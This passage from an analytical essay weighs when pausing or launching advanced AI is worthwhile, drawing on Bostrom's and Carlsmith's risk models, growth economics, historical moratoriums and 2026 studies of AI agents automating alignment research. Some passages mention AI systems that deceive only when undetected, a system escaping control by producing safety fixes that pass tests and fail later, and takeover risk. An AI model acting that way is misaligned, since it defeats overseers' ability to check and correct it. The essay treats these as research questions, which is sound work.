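This reply is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger systems. Auditing a model that can't yet hide its intentions gives auditors no practice at catching one that can. Researchers can partly get around this by training a weaker model to deceive them and then trying to catch it, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. The value of early work therefore depends on how many of its methods still work on later models, which researchers can measure only one generation at a time.

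Even if Bostrom is right, his argument is about when to pause and gives no reason to rush a launch. Developers could continue until they had a system worth studying, then keep it in the laboratory. But waiting adds more risk at that stage. In the earlier example, a year of waiting added 0.1 points of cumulative hazard before the dangerous period and 1 point during it. A late year of waiting is therefore better only if its safety work lowers the risk by at least 0.9 points more than the same work would have done earlier. If the risk at launch is 20%, and a late year cuts it by a tenth while an early year cuts it by a fiftieth, the difference is 1.6 points and the late pause is better. If the early year cuts it by a fifteenth, the difference is about 0.7 points and the early pause is better. Nobody has measured how much safety work in either year would reduce the risk.

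A late pause would have smaller downsides if developers did not release the new system, but they would have to keep it from escaping and keep rivals from stealing it.

### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

If AI systems can do safety research, each month of a pause could produce far more of it. Several studies in 2026 tested how well they do this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs safety failures in language models with very little human help. The agent reduced how often models flattered their users, showed political bias or gave in to one type of jailbreak, a prompt written to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

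A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether alignment research can keep pace with ever faster gains in capability. The test problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for the problem people will face in supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score runs from 0%, if the strong model learns no more than its weak teacher knows, to 100%, if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

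*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers reached 23% on an alignment task after seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after five. The copies used a total of 800 hours of research time, at a cost of $18,000. One person working forty hours a week would need twenty weeks to work that many hours.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered a wider range of faults. It targeted ten known failures of language models, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks, that public tests can already measure. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods and data for retraining a model, saw the scores and tried again. They aimed to improve the model on several safety tests at once without making it less capable.

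According to Anthropic, the agents found fixes for all ten failures. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model had deceived people in 40 of 100 test cases, it would still do so in 32 after the human fix and in 6 after the agents' fix. The best fixes also raised scores on tests the agents had not seen during their search, and on Petri, a tool that simulates long hostile conversations with a model.

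The fixes kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. If model size doubled every six months, as training computing power has, that would be about thirteen months' growth. Size tends to grow more slowly, so the increase probably represents a longer period. A fix found during a one-year pause might well still work on the next generation or two of models. After a five-year pause with a thousandfold growth in computing power, developers could build models far outside the range the researchers tested.

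The study shows that a lot of safety work can fit into a short time at fixed capability, at least on failures that can already be measured. It is much harder to infer how far that work would lower the risk at launch. If every route to catastrophe ran through the kind of deception that the tests detect, closing 85% of the gap might lower the risk by about 85%. If only a fifth of the risk came from that deception, the same fix would lower the total by 17%. And if the main danger were a system that deceives people only when it is sure of getting away with it, the fix might achieve nothing, because the tests would not detect that behaviour. Chen and colleagues write that whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI is "hard to measure", and they give this as a reason for choosing failures that have public tests.

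*Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the study, argues that tests are now the bottleneck. Agents can generate and try out ideas for about $4 an hour each, but they need good tests to practise on. The $4 figure leaves out the cost of the chips that train the models, so it isn't comparable with the $150 an hour that the study gives for human researchers. If tests are the bottleneck, a pause would add little progress on faults that already have a test, since agents can work through those in days or weeks. The extra months would most help the people who design tests for faults that don't have one yet. Their work is slower because they first have to imagine how a system smarter than themselves might go wrong.

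There are other reasons not to treat these results as a forecast. Agents that can raise a score for honesty can presumably also raise a score for programming, and if developers use them equally for both, capability may stay ahead of safety. Some sceptics also expect that any AI able to do the hardest parts of safety research will already be too dangerous to trust with them. A system trying to escape control would have reason to produce a fix that passed the tests and failed later. People would then have to check the work, and the pace of research would again depend on how fast humans can think.

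### Turning guesses into a yearly rate

No one has measured g, so the only figures are people's judgements. In an online discussion of AI safety, one participant guessed that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if developers did huge amounts of ordinary machine-learning research very well at the relevant time. Another replied that a 90% cut couldn't be right, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

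If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, ten independent methods that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would bring it down to 5.4%. But all ten might rely on one assumption, such as that a model's written reasoning reflects what it is really doing. If there is a 30% chance that this assumption is false and none of the methods works, the average remaining risk is about 19%. An eleventh method of the same kind would hardly help, but a year spent checking the assumption might.

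The guess didn't include a length of time, so the next table shows the yearly fall in risk that each figure would imply if the work took one, three or ten years.

| Fall in risk | Work takes 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 5% | 90% a year | 54% a year | 21% a year |
| From 50% to 19% | 62% a year | 28% a year | 9% a year |

These rates differ by a factor of ten and all come from one person's intuition and one objection to it. They also apply to a large, well-run effort made when it would help most, so an ordinary year of pausing would presumably achieve less.

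### What restraint buys, and when it stops being worth the price

Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, and the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, each year of delay means facing them for another year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks reductions of this size would be easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades.

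His figure for individual deaths matches today's actual death rate, and he considers the 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model importantly too high.

The initial risk affects how easy the minimum is to reach. This table shows the minimum as the fraction of the risk that a year of safety work has to remove.

| Risk at launch | To gain 0.1 points in a year | To gain 1 point in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% of the risk | 2% |
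| 20% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | all of it |

For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, delay is worthwhile only if safety researchers remove at least one two-hundredth of that risk in the first year. They would fall short only if they made almost no progress. At a 1% risk, they would need to remove a tenth of it every year. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who ignore how quickly the risk is falling when they say restraint would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less.

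The 0.1% leaves out danger from AI systems already in use. If those systems add a state risk of 1% a year, which is within the range of published figures, the first column's target rises from 0.1 points to about 1.1, and researchers facing a 20% risk would have to remove more than 5% of it a year. Carlsmith expects the risk of a biological catastrophe to grow as AI spreads the relevant skills, and regards this as an argument for pausing earlier if people are going to pause at all. He also doubts that superintelligence would end such dangers at once. If it didn't, waiting for it would add less risk than the calculation assumes.

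All of this describes an ideal pause that starts and stops at sensible times and has no other effects. Carlsmith thinks an ideal civilisation would hold back for several years, and that the first years would be the most valuable because researchers could solve the easiest problems first. In practice, he worries most that enforcing a pause across rival countries would concentrate power, for example by merging all advanced AI projects into one or by relying on a single state's military superiority. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian governments.

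So in his view, restraint can stop being worthwhile even while a substantial risk of misalignment remains. He warns against refusing to resume development until there is a formal proof of safety or almost every expert agrees, because the background danger continues in the meantime. He also rejects the advice to focus entirely on a ban and abandon technical alignment research. If restraint lasts only a few years, the risk left when it ends depends on what people learn in that time.

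## How long is it worth waiting if safety improves?

Carlsmith's minimum of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year comes from comparing how much a year of safety work reduces the risk at launch with the harm from a year of waiting. Anyone who knew how fast the risk was falling could use this comparison to choose a launch date. The best date depends heavily on which harms of waiting are counted. If the only harm counted is the chance that humanity ends during the wait, the best date can be decades away. If deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime are also counted, it can be a few months away.

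### The wait that is best for humanity's survival

Bostrom cites Binder (2021) for a minimal model of how long to wait. The chance of getting through a wait of T years and then the launch is e^(−bT) × (1 − p), as in the earlier single-launch formula, but the launch risk p now falls as the wait gets longer.

One more year of waiting lowers the chance of getting through the wait by a proportion b. It also raises the chance that the launch succeeds. Write r for the proportional rate at which the risk at launch falls. The chance of success, 1 − p, then grows by r × p a year, which is a proportional gain of r × p/(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as this gain is larger than b, and the two are equal when:

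p = b / (b + r)

Suppose the risk at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year (a continuous rate r of about 0.105), while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Waiting the first year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, or 25 times the background hazard. The yearly gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the background hazard after about 29 years, when the risk at launch reaches 0.94%.

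The total risk, counting catastrophes from any source, is then 3.8% instead of 20%. Most of the improvement comes early. The total is 7.9% with a launch after ten years and 4.4% after twenty. Waiting too long raises it again, to 5.9% after sixty years, nearly all of it from the wait itself.

The best wait depends on both rates. These are the waits for a risk that starts at 20%, with the risk at launch in brackets:

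| Background hazard | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 300 years (1.0%) | 51 years (0.09%) | 10 years (0.01%) |
| 0.1% a year | 79 years (9.0%) | 29 years (0.9%) | 7 years (0.1%) |
| 1% a year | launch now (20%) | 8 years (8.7%) | 4 years (1.4%) |

According to *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it if not. By the formula, however, a high risk from AI is a reason to wait only if that risk is falling. With an annual background hazard of 0.1%, a 20% risk from AI has to fall by at least 0.4% of its value each year, or waiting raises the total risk.

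If the background hazard stays constant, extinction is eventually certain without a launch, so launching at some point is better than never launching, however dangerous the launch is. The model treats all successful launches as equally good and ignores outcomes worse than extinction.

A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it fears a nuclear war and puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, then under the same formula it launches once the risk falls to 8.7%, instead of waiting for 0.94%. Publishing a safety technique could then do harm. Suppose the risk at launch is 12%, so this government is holding back, and somebody publishes a method that cuts the risk to 8%. The government launches, and the whole world faces the 8% risk. Without the new method, if the crisis had passed within a year and the world had then waited as long as was best for humanity,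 the total risk would have been about 4%.

### The wait that is best for people alive now

Bostrom asks how long a wait would give people now alive the most years of life on average. In his model, their yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. He sets m₀ at 1/40 (2.5%) and m₁ at 1/1,400 (about 0.07%). These values match the life expectancies he uses to compare launching now with never launching.

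A person who waits one more year lives through that year and then faces a safer launch. But they may die before it happens and lose the long life that success would have given them. A successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, so the gains and losses balance when:

1 + r × p/m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With the same 20% risk falling by 10% a year, waiting is only just worthwhile at first. At the initial rates, a person who waits a year gains 29.5 years from the safer launch, plus the year they live while waiting, and loses 28 years from the chance of dying before the launch. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of 18.6%, and safety researchers lower the risk to that level after 8.1 months.

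| Launch | Risk at launch | Total risk from any source | Expected years for a person alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 20% | 1,120 |
| After 8 months | 18.6% | 18.7% | 1,121 |
| After 29 years | 0.9% | 3.8% | 692 |

The two formulas are almost the same, but the one that counts the survival of individuals gives a wait of eight months, and the one that counts the survival of humanity gives 29 years. If someone dies in the twentieth year of a wait, humanity carries on, and people born in the meantime can still benefit from a successful launch. That death doesn't affect a calculation about extinction, but the person who died can no longer benefit. In Bostrom's model, such deaths are 25 times as frequent as human extinction is at a background hazard of 0.1%.

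The eight-month figure is sensitive to its assumptions, including the death rate of 2.5%. Carlsmith's 0.75%, today's actual rate, fits better because the balance at any moment depends on how many people are dying then. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the same example.

| Assumption | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's figures | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Today's actual death rate, 0.75% a year | 6.0% | 11 years |
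| Success gives a life expectancy of 60 years | 6.4% | 11 years |
| Success gives 1,400 years to one person in ten, and nothing extra to the rest | 14.8% | 2.8 years |
| Success gives a million years | 19.2% | 5 months |

The 11-year wait calculated from today's death rate is a little too long, because the people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age. Even so, correcting that one input closes much of the gap between the two formulas. Some readers objected that the 1,400 years is arbitrary and that Bostrom could as well have chosen a million. A million would hardly change the answer, though shorter lives after success would change it a great deal.

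### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour short waits

Bostrom's paper gives the best wait for a range of starting risks and rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
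| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The paper lists a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls 1% a year, the same as for an 80% risk, but its formula gives 31.4 years.

If safety improves very slowly, another year of waiting removes almost none of the risk, and people die in the meantime, so nearly any risk is acceptable under the formula. If safety improves very quickly, only a small risk is acceptable, but researchers soon reach that level. Long waits are best only when safety improves slowly enough that reaching an acceptable risk takes many years, but fast enough to justify the wait.

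So each starting risk has a longest worthwhile wait, whatever the rate of progress. In Bostrom's model, the longest wait from a 50% risk is about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls 7.5% a year. From a 20% risk, it is 3.3 years, which occurs when the risk falls 24% a year. If a 20% risk falls by less than 9.2% a year, it is best to launch immediately. The same pattern holds for humanity's survival, but over much longer periods. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the longest worthwhile wait from a 20% risk is about 80 years.

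This makes it hard to say what pessimism about safety research implies. If researchers are making no progress, these assumptions favour launching rather than the longer pause a pessimist might expect, unless the risk is so high that never launching is best.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one after another. These are the best waits for a risk that falls by 10% a year:

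| Assumptions | Starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts the same | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and people are moderately averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

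Discounting lengthens the wait because the discount rate appears with m₀ and r in the formula's denominator, which lowers the risk at which launching is best.

If life after success is also better, each year of waiting delays that better life, so the best wait is shorter. But even if life after success were infinitely good, a person facing a 50% risk that was falling by 10% a year would do best to wait about 3.6 years, because a few years of safety work raise the chance of living to enjoy it. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting shortens the wait, because people who discount the future value the better life less the later it comes.

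To account for risk aversion, Bostrom assumes that the value of a life grows with the 0.74th power of its discounted years, a typical estimate from health economics. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Assuming this much risk aversion adds about a year or two to the waits in the table, but the risk at launch is still high. Someone who faces a 50% risk at the start launches when it has fallen to 20.6%.

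### When the benefit is wealth

In Charles Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom describes it, a society runs an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. The society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a tenth in every later year but carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. This is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption (10% divided by 1%). The value of a year of life starts at six years' consumption and rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them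 and they have more to lose by dying.

If every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit (a γ of 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model), the value of life reaches ten after forty years. By then consumption has risen 55-fold, and the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%. With a γ of 2, it reaches ten after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4.4%. So two people who agree on the danger and the growth rate can reach answers decades apart because one of them benefits much less from being rich.

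Longer life does not lose its value in this way, which is why Jones's society accepts far more risk if the AI also reduces mortality. An extra year of life gives people more time to enjoy what they have, so it is worth more to them the richer they are. If advanced AI would bring wealth but little extra life, the case for caution is much stronger than Bostrom's tables suggest.

Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress from pausing or investment, and economic growth without AI. Both additions should make a pause more attractive, because the AI is safer when people turn it back on and they still get richer while it is off.

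### Fast progress that does not last

All these calculations assume a constant rate of safety progress, which may be unrealistic over decades. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the system exists, and modeling it requires a changing rate. In one of his scenarios, where the system already exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then at 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

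With discounting, better lives and risk aversion included, the best wait is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each wait ends when safety progress slows down. Starting from 20%, waiting 1.3 years lowers the risk at launch to about 10.5%.

Diminishing returns also weaken the case for waiting decades to improve humanity's chance of survival. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the total risk in this scenario is 10.6% with a wait of 1.3 years and 8.7% with a wait of 6.3 years. The total is lowest, at 7.8%, with a wait of about 33 years. The last 27 years of that wait lower the total by less than one percentage point.

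Bostrom also considers scenarios in which the system is still some years off and people can speed up its development. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that is, to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose the system would arrive in five years, the risk would fall by 5% a year until then, and the windfall would follow. If the risk starts at 20%, people alive now do best if the system is built immediately and launched after a 1.3-year pause, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived.

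That advice raises the total risk in this example. If nobody hurries, the best plan for people alive now is to let the five years pass and then pause for 9.4 months. The risk at launch is about 9.4%, versus 10.5% for the hurried plan. Even including the background hazard during the longer wait, the slower plan's total risk is about 0.7 percentage points lower. On the impersonal arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, a reduction of that size would justify a delay of millions of years.

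### Deaths during the wait and safety tests

The death rate might change once the system exists. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be an increase. AI slightly less advanced than the finished system could spread bioweapons or set off a war, while new medicines need years of trials before they could lower the death rate. The next table uses the same windfall scenario.

| Yearly chance of dying before launch | Starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
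|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

The prospect of longer life can justify waiting. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Over those fifty years, people now alive would face less risk of death than they would in ten years at today's rates.

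The last extension adds safety tests. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is and starts by treating seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the decision-maker launches when the results are good enough. Passing several tests in a row leads to an earlier launch, and failing tests delays it.

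Tests made people better off on average in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but they lowered the average risk at launch in only four. In the scenario above, they delayed the launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress during the middle years, they brought the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raised the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. A decision-maker who wants the greatest benefit for people alive now uses some of what the tests reveal to launch earlier, while one who cared about the total risk would set a stricter standard for the same tests.

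### Objections to counting only people alive now

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's paper reckless, though he names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. The paper leaves out future generations, on whom Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* rested. Haggstrom expects Bostrom to reply that he only worked out what one moral view implies, but thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and leave the one that includes future generations for later.

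Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view, like a faction in a parliament, and finds it useful to examine one component at a time. Defenders add that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Critics reply that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and that few people are indifferent to it.

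The critics' point changes the results considerably. One of them ran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and chose the latest launch date that kept the loss within that limit. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait is 10.9 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is 6.4% instead of 18.6%. If people would give up only 1%, the wait is 3.4 years and the risk is 14%. Life expectancy barely changes over the first few years of waiting, so even slight concern for future generations is enough to delay the launch by years.

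Another critic calculated that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, maximizing average life expectancy means launching while the risk is still 32%, which gives an average of 774 years. Waiting forty years would cut the risk to about 6%, but the average would drop to about 507 years, mostly because 63% of the people now alive would die before the launch. Readers appalled by a launch at 32% risk presumably care about something besides average life expectancy.

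People may also count other people's lives when they weigh a delay. Bostrom discusses grandparents who would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and argues that younger people who want an earlier one for their parents' sake roughly cancel this out. Haggstrom objects that this argument still covers only people alive today, while he also cares about later generations. Other critics mention wanting the world not to end, or wanting to live in a world they understand. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in the same way, because younger people have no opposing wish.

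Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want for themselves. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Acting on the calculation anyway would, he thinks, be paternalism he can't support. He would want the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all.

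Bostrom compares an AI launch to surgery, where the patient decides. He replies to a similar complaint that analysing the trade-offs can inform a patient's choice, and that one can study what serves people's interests without settling who should decide. That seems right as a defence of doing the calculations. But a patient can refuse an operation that others want, while nobody could opt out of a launch that killed everyone, so the comparison makes consent more important than the paper suggests.

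The best wait also depends on whether extra years would be worth having. Some people think that a life is complete at about seventy and gains little after that. Bostrom concedes that this view would make the best wait significantly longer, since young people would have much to lose from an early launch and little to gain. He rejects the view because he thinks the people who hold it confuse being old with being ill. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that old people value their remaining time, though it is weak evidence about whether anyone wants another thousand years.

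Other critics object to treating immediate death as the worst outcome. If superintelligent AI obeyed only a few powerful people, everyone else might live for a very long time in servitude. If one failed launch in five led to 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, then in the basic example it would be worth waiting 2.4 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 15.5% instead of 18.6%.

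Some critics also think people have options besides superintelligence and death. If doctors could preserve people's brains well enough for a later superintelligence to revive them, those who died during the wait would lose much less. Bostrom's side accepts that progress in brain preservation or longevity medicine would make it worth waiting longer, but points out that hardly anyone has signed up for preservation, even though existing methods might work.

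### How much extra risk is a year worth?

In debates, people often skip the models and simply name the amount of existential risk they would accept to launch a year sooner. The participant in the 2025 debate who guessed at a common-sense limit of 5% to 20% on expected deaths put this amount at about 0.1 percentage points. Most of that reflects the danger of war, pandemics and other shocks. The participant assumed that the United States was already acting strongly against misaligned AI, and put the chance of a shock that could end that effort at around 1% a year. If such a shock raised the risk from AI by ten points, each year of delay would add 0.1 points of risk. Counting only the people who die while waiting, the participant would accept 0.002 points to launch a year sooner.

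An opponent thought common sense was closer to 1 point than to 0.1, because societies spend vast sums on health care and very little on preventing extinction. The opponent also cited falling birth rates and high public debt as signs that people care mostly about those already alive. The reply was that people also spend little on ageing research, and care more about their children growing up than about old people living longer.

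A third participant found even 0.1 points very high, doubted that any government would accept it if it faced the choice directly, and guessed about 0.01 for society. However, governments already tolerate risks of nuclear war that they could reduce by giving up other things. The wording of the question may also matter, since accepting 0.1 points to speed up by a year feels worse than failing to avoid 0.1 points by slowing down.

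The next table shows what each rate implies for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The first row uses the rate implicit in Bostrom's basic model at the moment of launch.

| Extra risk accepted to launch a year sooner | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (Bostrom's basic model) | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 1 point | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 0.1 points | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.01 points | 0.09% | 51 years |
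| 0.002 points | 0.02% | 66 years |

The rates differ by a factor of a thousand and the waits by a factor of a hundred. None of the rates comes from a survey, and the longest waits depend on safety researchers keeping up the same pace for half a century.

The two main opponents disagreed less about values than these figures suggest. The participant who proposed 0.1 points thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. The one who proposed 1 point doubted that delay would reduce the risk more than slightly. If a five-year pause did halve a 20% risk, the risk would fall by 2.6 points in the first year and 1.5 points in the fifth, so both exchange rates would justify the whole pause. At that pace of progress, even Bostrom's basic formula would give a wait of about two years.

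## Can a temporary delay lead to lasting safety?

Those waiting times rest on the assumption that somebody can choose a launch date and keep to it. In practice, a pause may end because a new government takes office, a rival catches up or a company loses patience, and nobody can know the date beforehand. It may also end because people have found a lasting way to make advanced AI safe. A simple model can include all these endings.

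### Three ways for restraint to end

We can model restraint as a period that ends in one of three ways. Each year, there is a chance h of a catastrophe, from AI already in use or from any other source. There is a chance s that people reach a secure state, for instance by working out how to launch superintelligent AI at negligible risk. There is also a chance q that restraint lapses, and then somebody launches superintelligent AI at the old risk p. If none of these happens, restraint continues and the same chances apply the next year.

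The chance that restraint ends in one particular way is that way's share of the three rates added together. A catastrophe during restraint counts in full. A lapse counts only in proportion to p, because most launches at a 20% risk succeed. So:

total risk = (h + q × p) / (h + s + q)

Suppose h is 0.2%, q is 10% and p is 20%. If people have no chance of reaching a secure state, the total risk is 2.2/10.2, or about 21.6%, which is higher than the 20% risk of launching immediately. If s is 3%, the total risk is 2.2/13.2, or about 16.7%. In that case restraint lasts seven and a half years on average, with a 76% chance of ending in a lapse, 23% in a secure state and 1.5% in catastrophe.

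Restraint lowers the total risk when the formula gives less than p. After multiplying out, the term q × p appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

s × p > h × (1 − p)

If restraint lapses, the world is back where it would have been without it, so there is no gain or loss. Reaching a secure state avoids a launch that would have failed with probability p. A catastrophe during restraint destroys a world whose launch would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Restraint therefore helps if p times the yearly chance of reaching a secure state, s, is larger than 1 − p times the yearly chance of a catastrophe during restraint. In the example, s has to be above 0.8% a year, or about 8% per decade.

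The lapse rate greatly affects how much restraint helps, but not whether it helps. The table gives the total risk for the same h and p.

| Average time until a lapse | s = 0 | s = 0.8% | s = 3% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20.3% | 20% | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| 10 years | 21.6% | 20% | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| 50 years | 27.3% | 20% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Restraint never lapses | 100% | 20% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

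Much of the debate about pauses concerns how long one could last. On these assumptions, a longer pause is better only if people have a good enough chance of finding lasting safety during it. If s is below 0.8%, extending the pause makes the catastrophe more likely.

The break-even value of s depends on both the risk at launch and the yearly risk during the delay, h. It is 0.2% a year if the risk at launch is 50%, and 3.8% if that risk is 5%. If AI already in use adds one percentage point a year to h, the break-even s in the main example rises from 0.8% to 4.8%.

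### What the model leaves out

The most serious simplification is that p never changes. Safety research could make the launch after a lapse less dangerous, and an overhang could make it more dangerous. Write p′ for the risk at launch after a lapse. The condition becomes:

s × p + q × (p − p′) > h × (1 − p)

The lapse rate now matters, because a lapse can itself lower or raise the total risk. With s at zero, restraint in the example still lowers the total risk if the launch after a lapse carries a risk below 18.4% instead of 20%. A modest improvement in safety methods can therefore make up for the lack of a route to lasting security. But with s at 3%, restraint raises the total risk if the launch after a lapse carries a risk above 24.4%.

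The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. As chips get cheaper, a ban becomes harder to enforce, so q probably rises. The chance of reaching a secure state may start near zero and grow as researchers and inspectors gain experience, or it may shrink as they run out of good ideas.

The model also assumes that a launch follows every lapse, although governments might pause again. If half of all lapses led to an identical new period of restraint, this would have the same effect as halving q. The total risk would fall from 16.7% to 14.6% with s at 3%, but rise from 21.6% to 23.1% with s at zero. Repeated pauses therefore reduce the total risk only if they have some chance of leading to lasting safety.

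Finally, the model counts only catastrophes. It leaves out deaths from ordinary causes while restraint lasts, and it treats every secure state as equally good, including one maintained by a worldwide dictatorship.

### Does one pause make the next one easier?

Supporters of an early pause often argue that it could be followed by another. During the first, governments would build the means to monitor large training runs and companies would learn how to stop them, and a later pause would build on both. If the early pause also produced AI systems that were better at philosophy and long-term strategy, those systems could help more during the later one.

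Their opponents think the willingness to pause is limited and should be saved for when a pause would do the most good. If people see a pause achieve nothing, they may refuse another. In one online exchange, an opponent guessed that a pause could be ten times more useful once AI could give researchers significant help, and said that a pause just after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

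Some past moratoriums were lifted, and others were followed by permanent bans. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, and they resumed once they had agreed on rules for containment. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, and the Soviet Union broke the pause in 1961, but two years later a treaty permanently banned tests above ground. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its reactors for three months, which led to the end of nuclear power there. The test ban is the encouraging case because a lasting agreement followed a pause that had lapsed. But an AI training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which anyone with the right instruments can detect.

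Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Twelve fit the model because each worsens one of its rates.

| What gets worse | How it could happen, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Danger during restraint (h) | The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and to dangers that better AI would have reduced. A recession makes people see life as a fight over limited resources. Countries accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. |
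| Chance of a secure state (s) | Bad rules produce paperwork in place of safety work. Supporters of AI close ranks and push safety researchers aside. Some campaigners turn to extremism, and governments lose the ability to make careful policy. |
| Chance of a lapse (q) | The pause comes too early, and people think it was pointless. Warnings go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and nobody listens the next time. The campaign advertises AI's strategic importance, and countries compete harder. Some signatories cheat. |
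| Risk at launch after a lapse (p) | Development moves to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security shifts it to the military, which may be worse at alignment. Chips and methods accumulate. |

The other two are that enforcing a pause makes the world more totalitarian, and that a brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban.

Bostrom calls these possibilities plausible but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Events since 2023 count a little against the possibility about unheeded warnings. That year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked for a pause of at least six months. AI companies kept training their models, and no catastrophe followed. Yet people kept listening to the warnings, and by 2026 the heads of the same companies were calling for a slower pace. Bostrom also allows that a failed campaign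 can do some good, for instance by making funding for safety research look like the moderate option.

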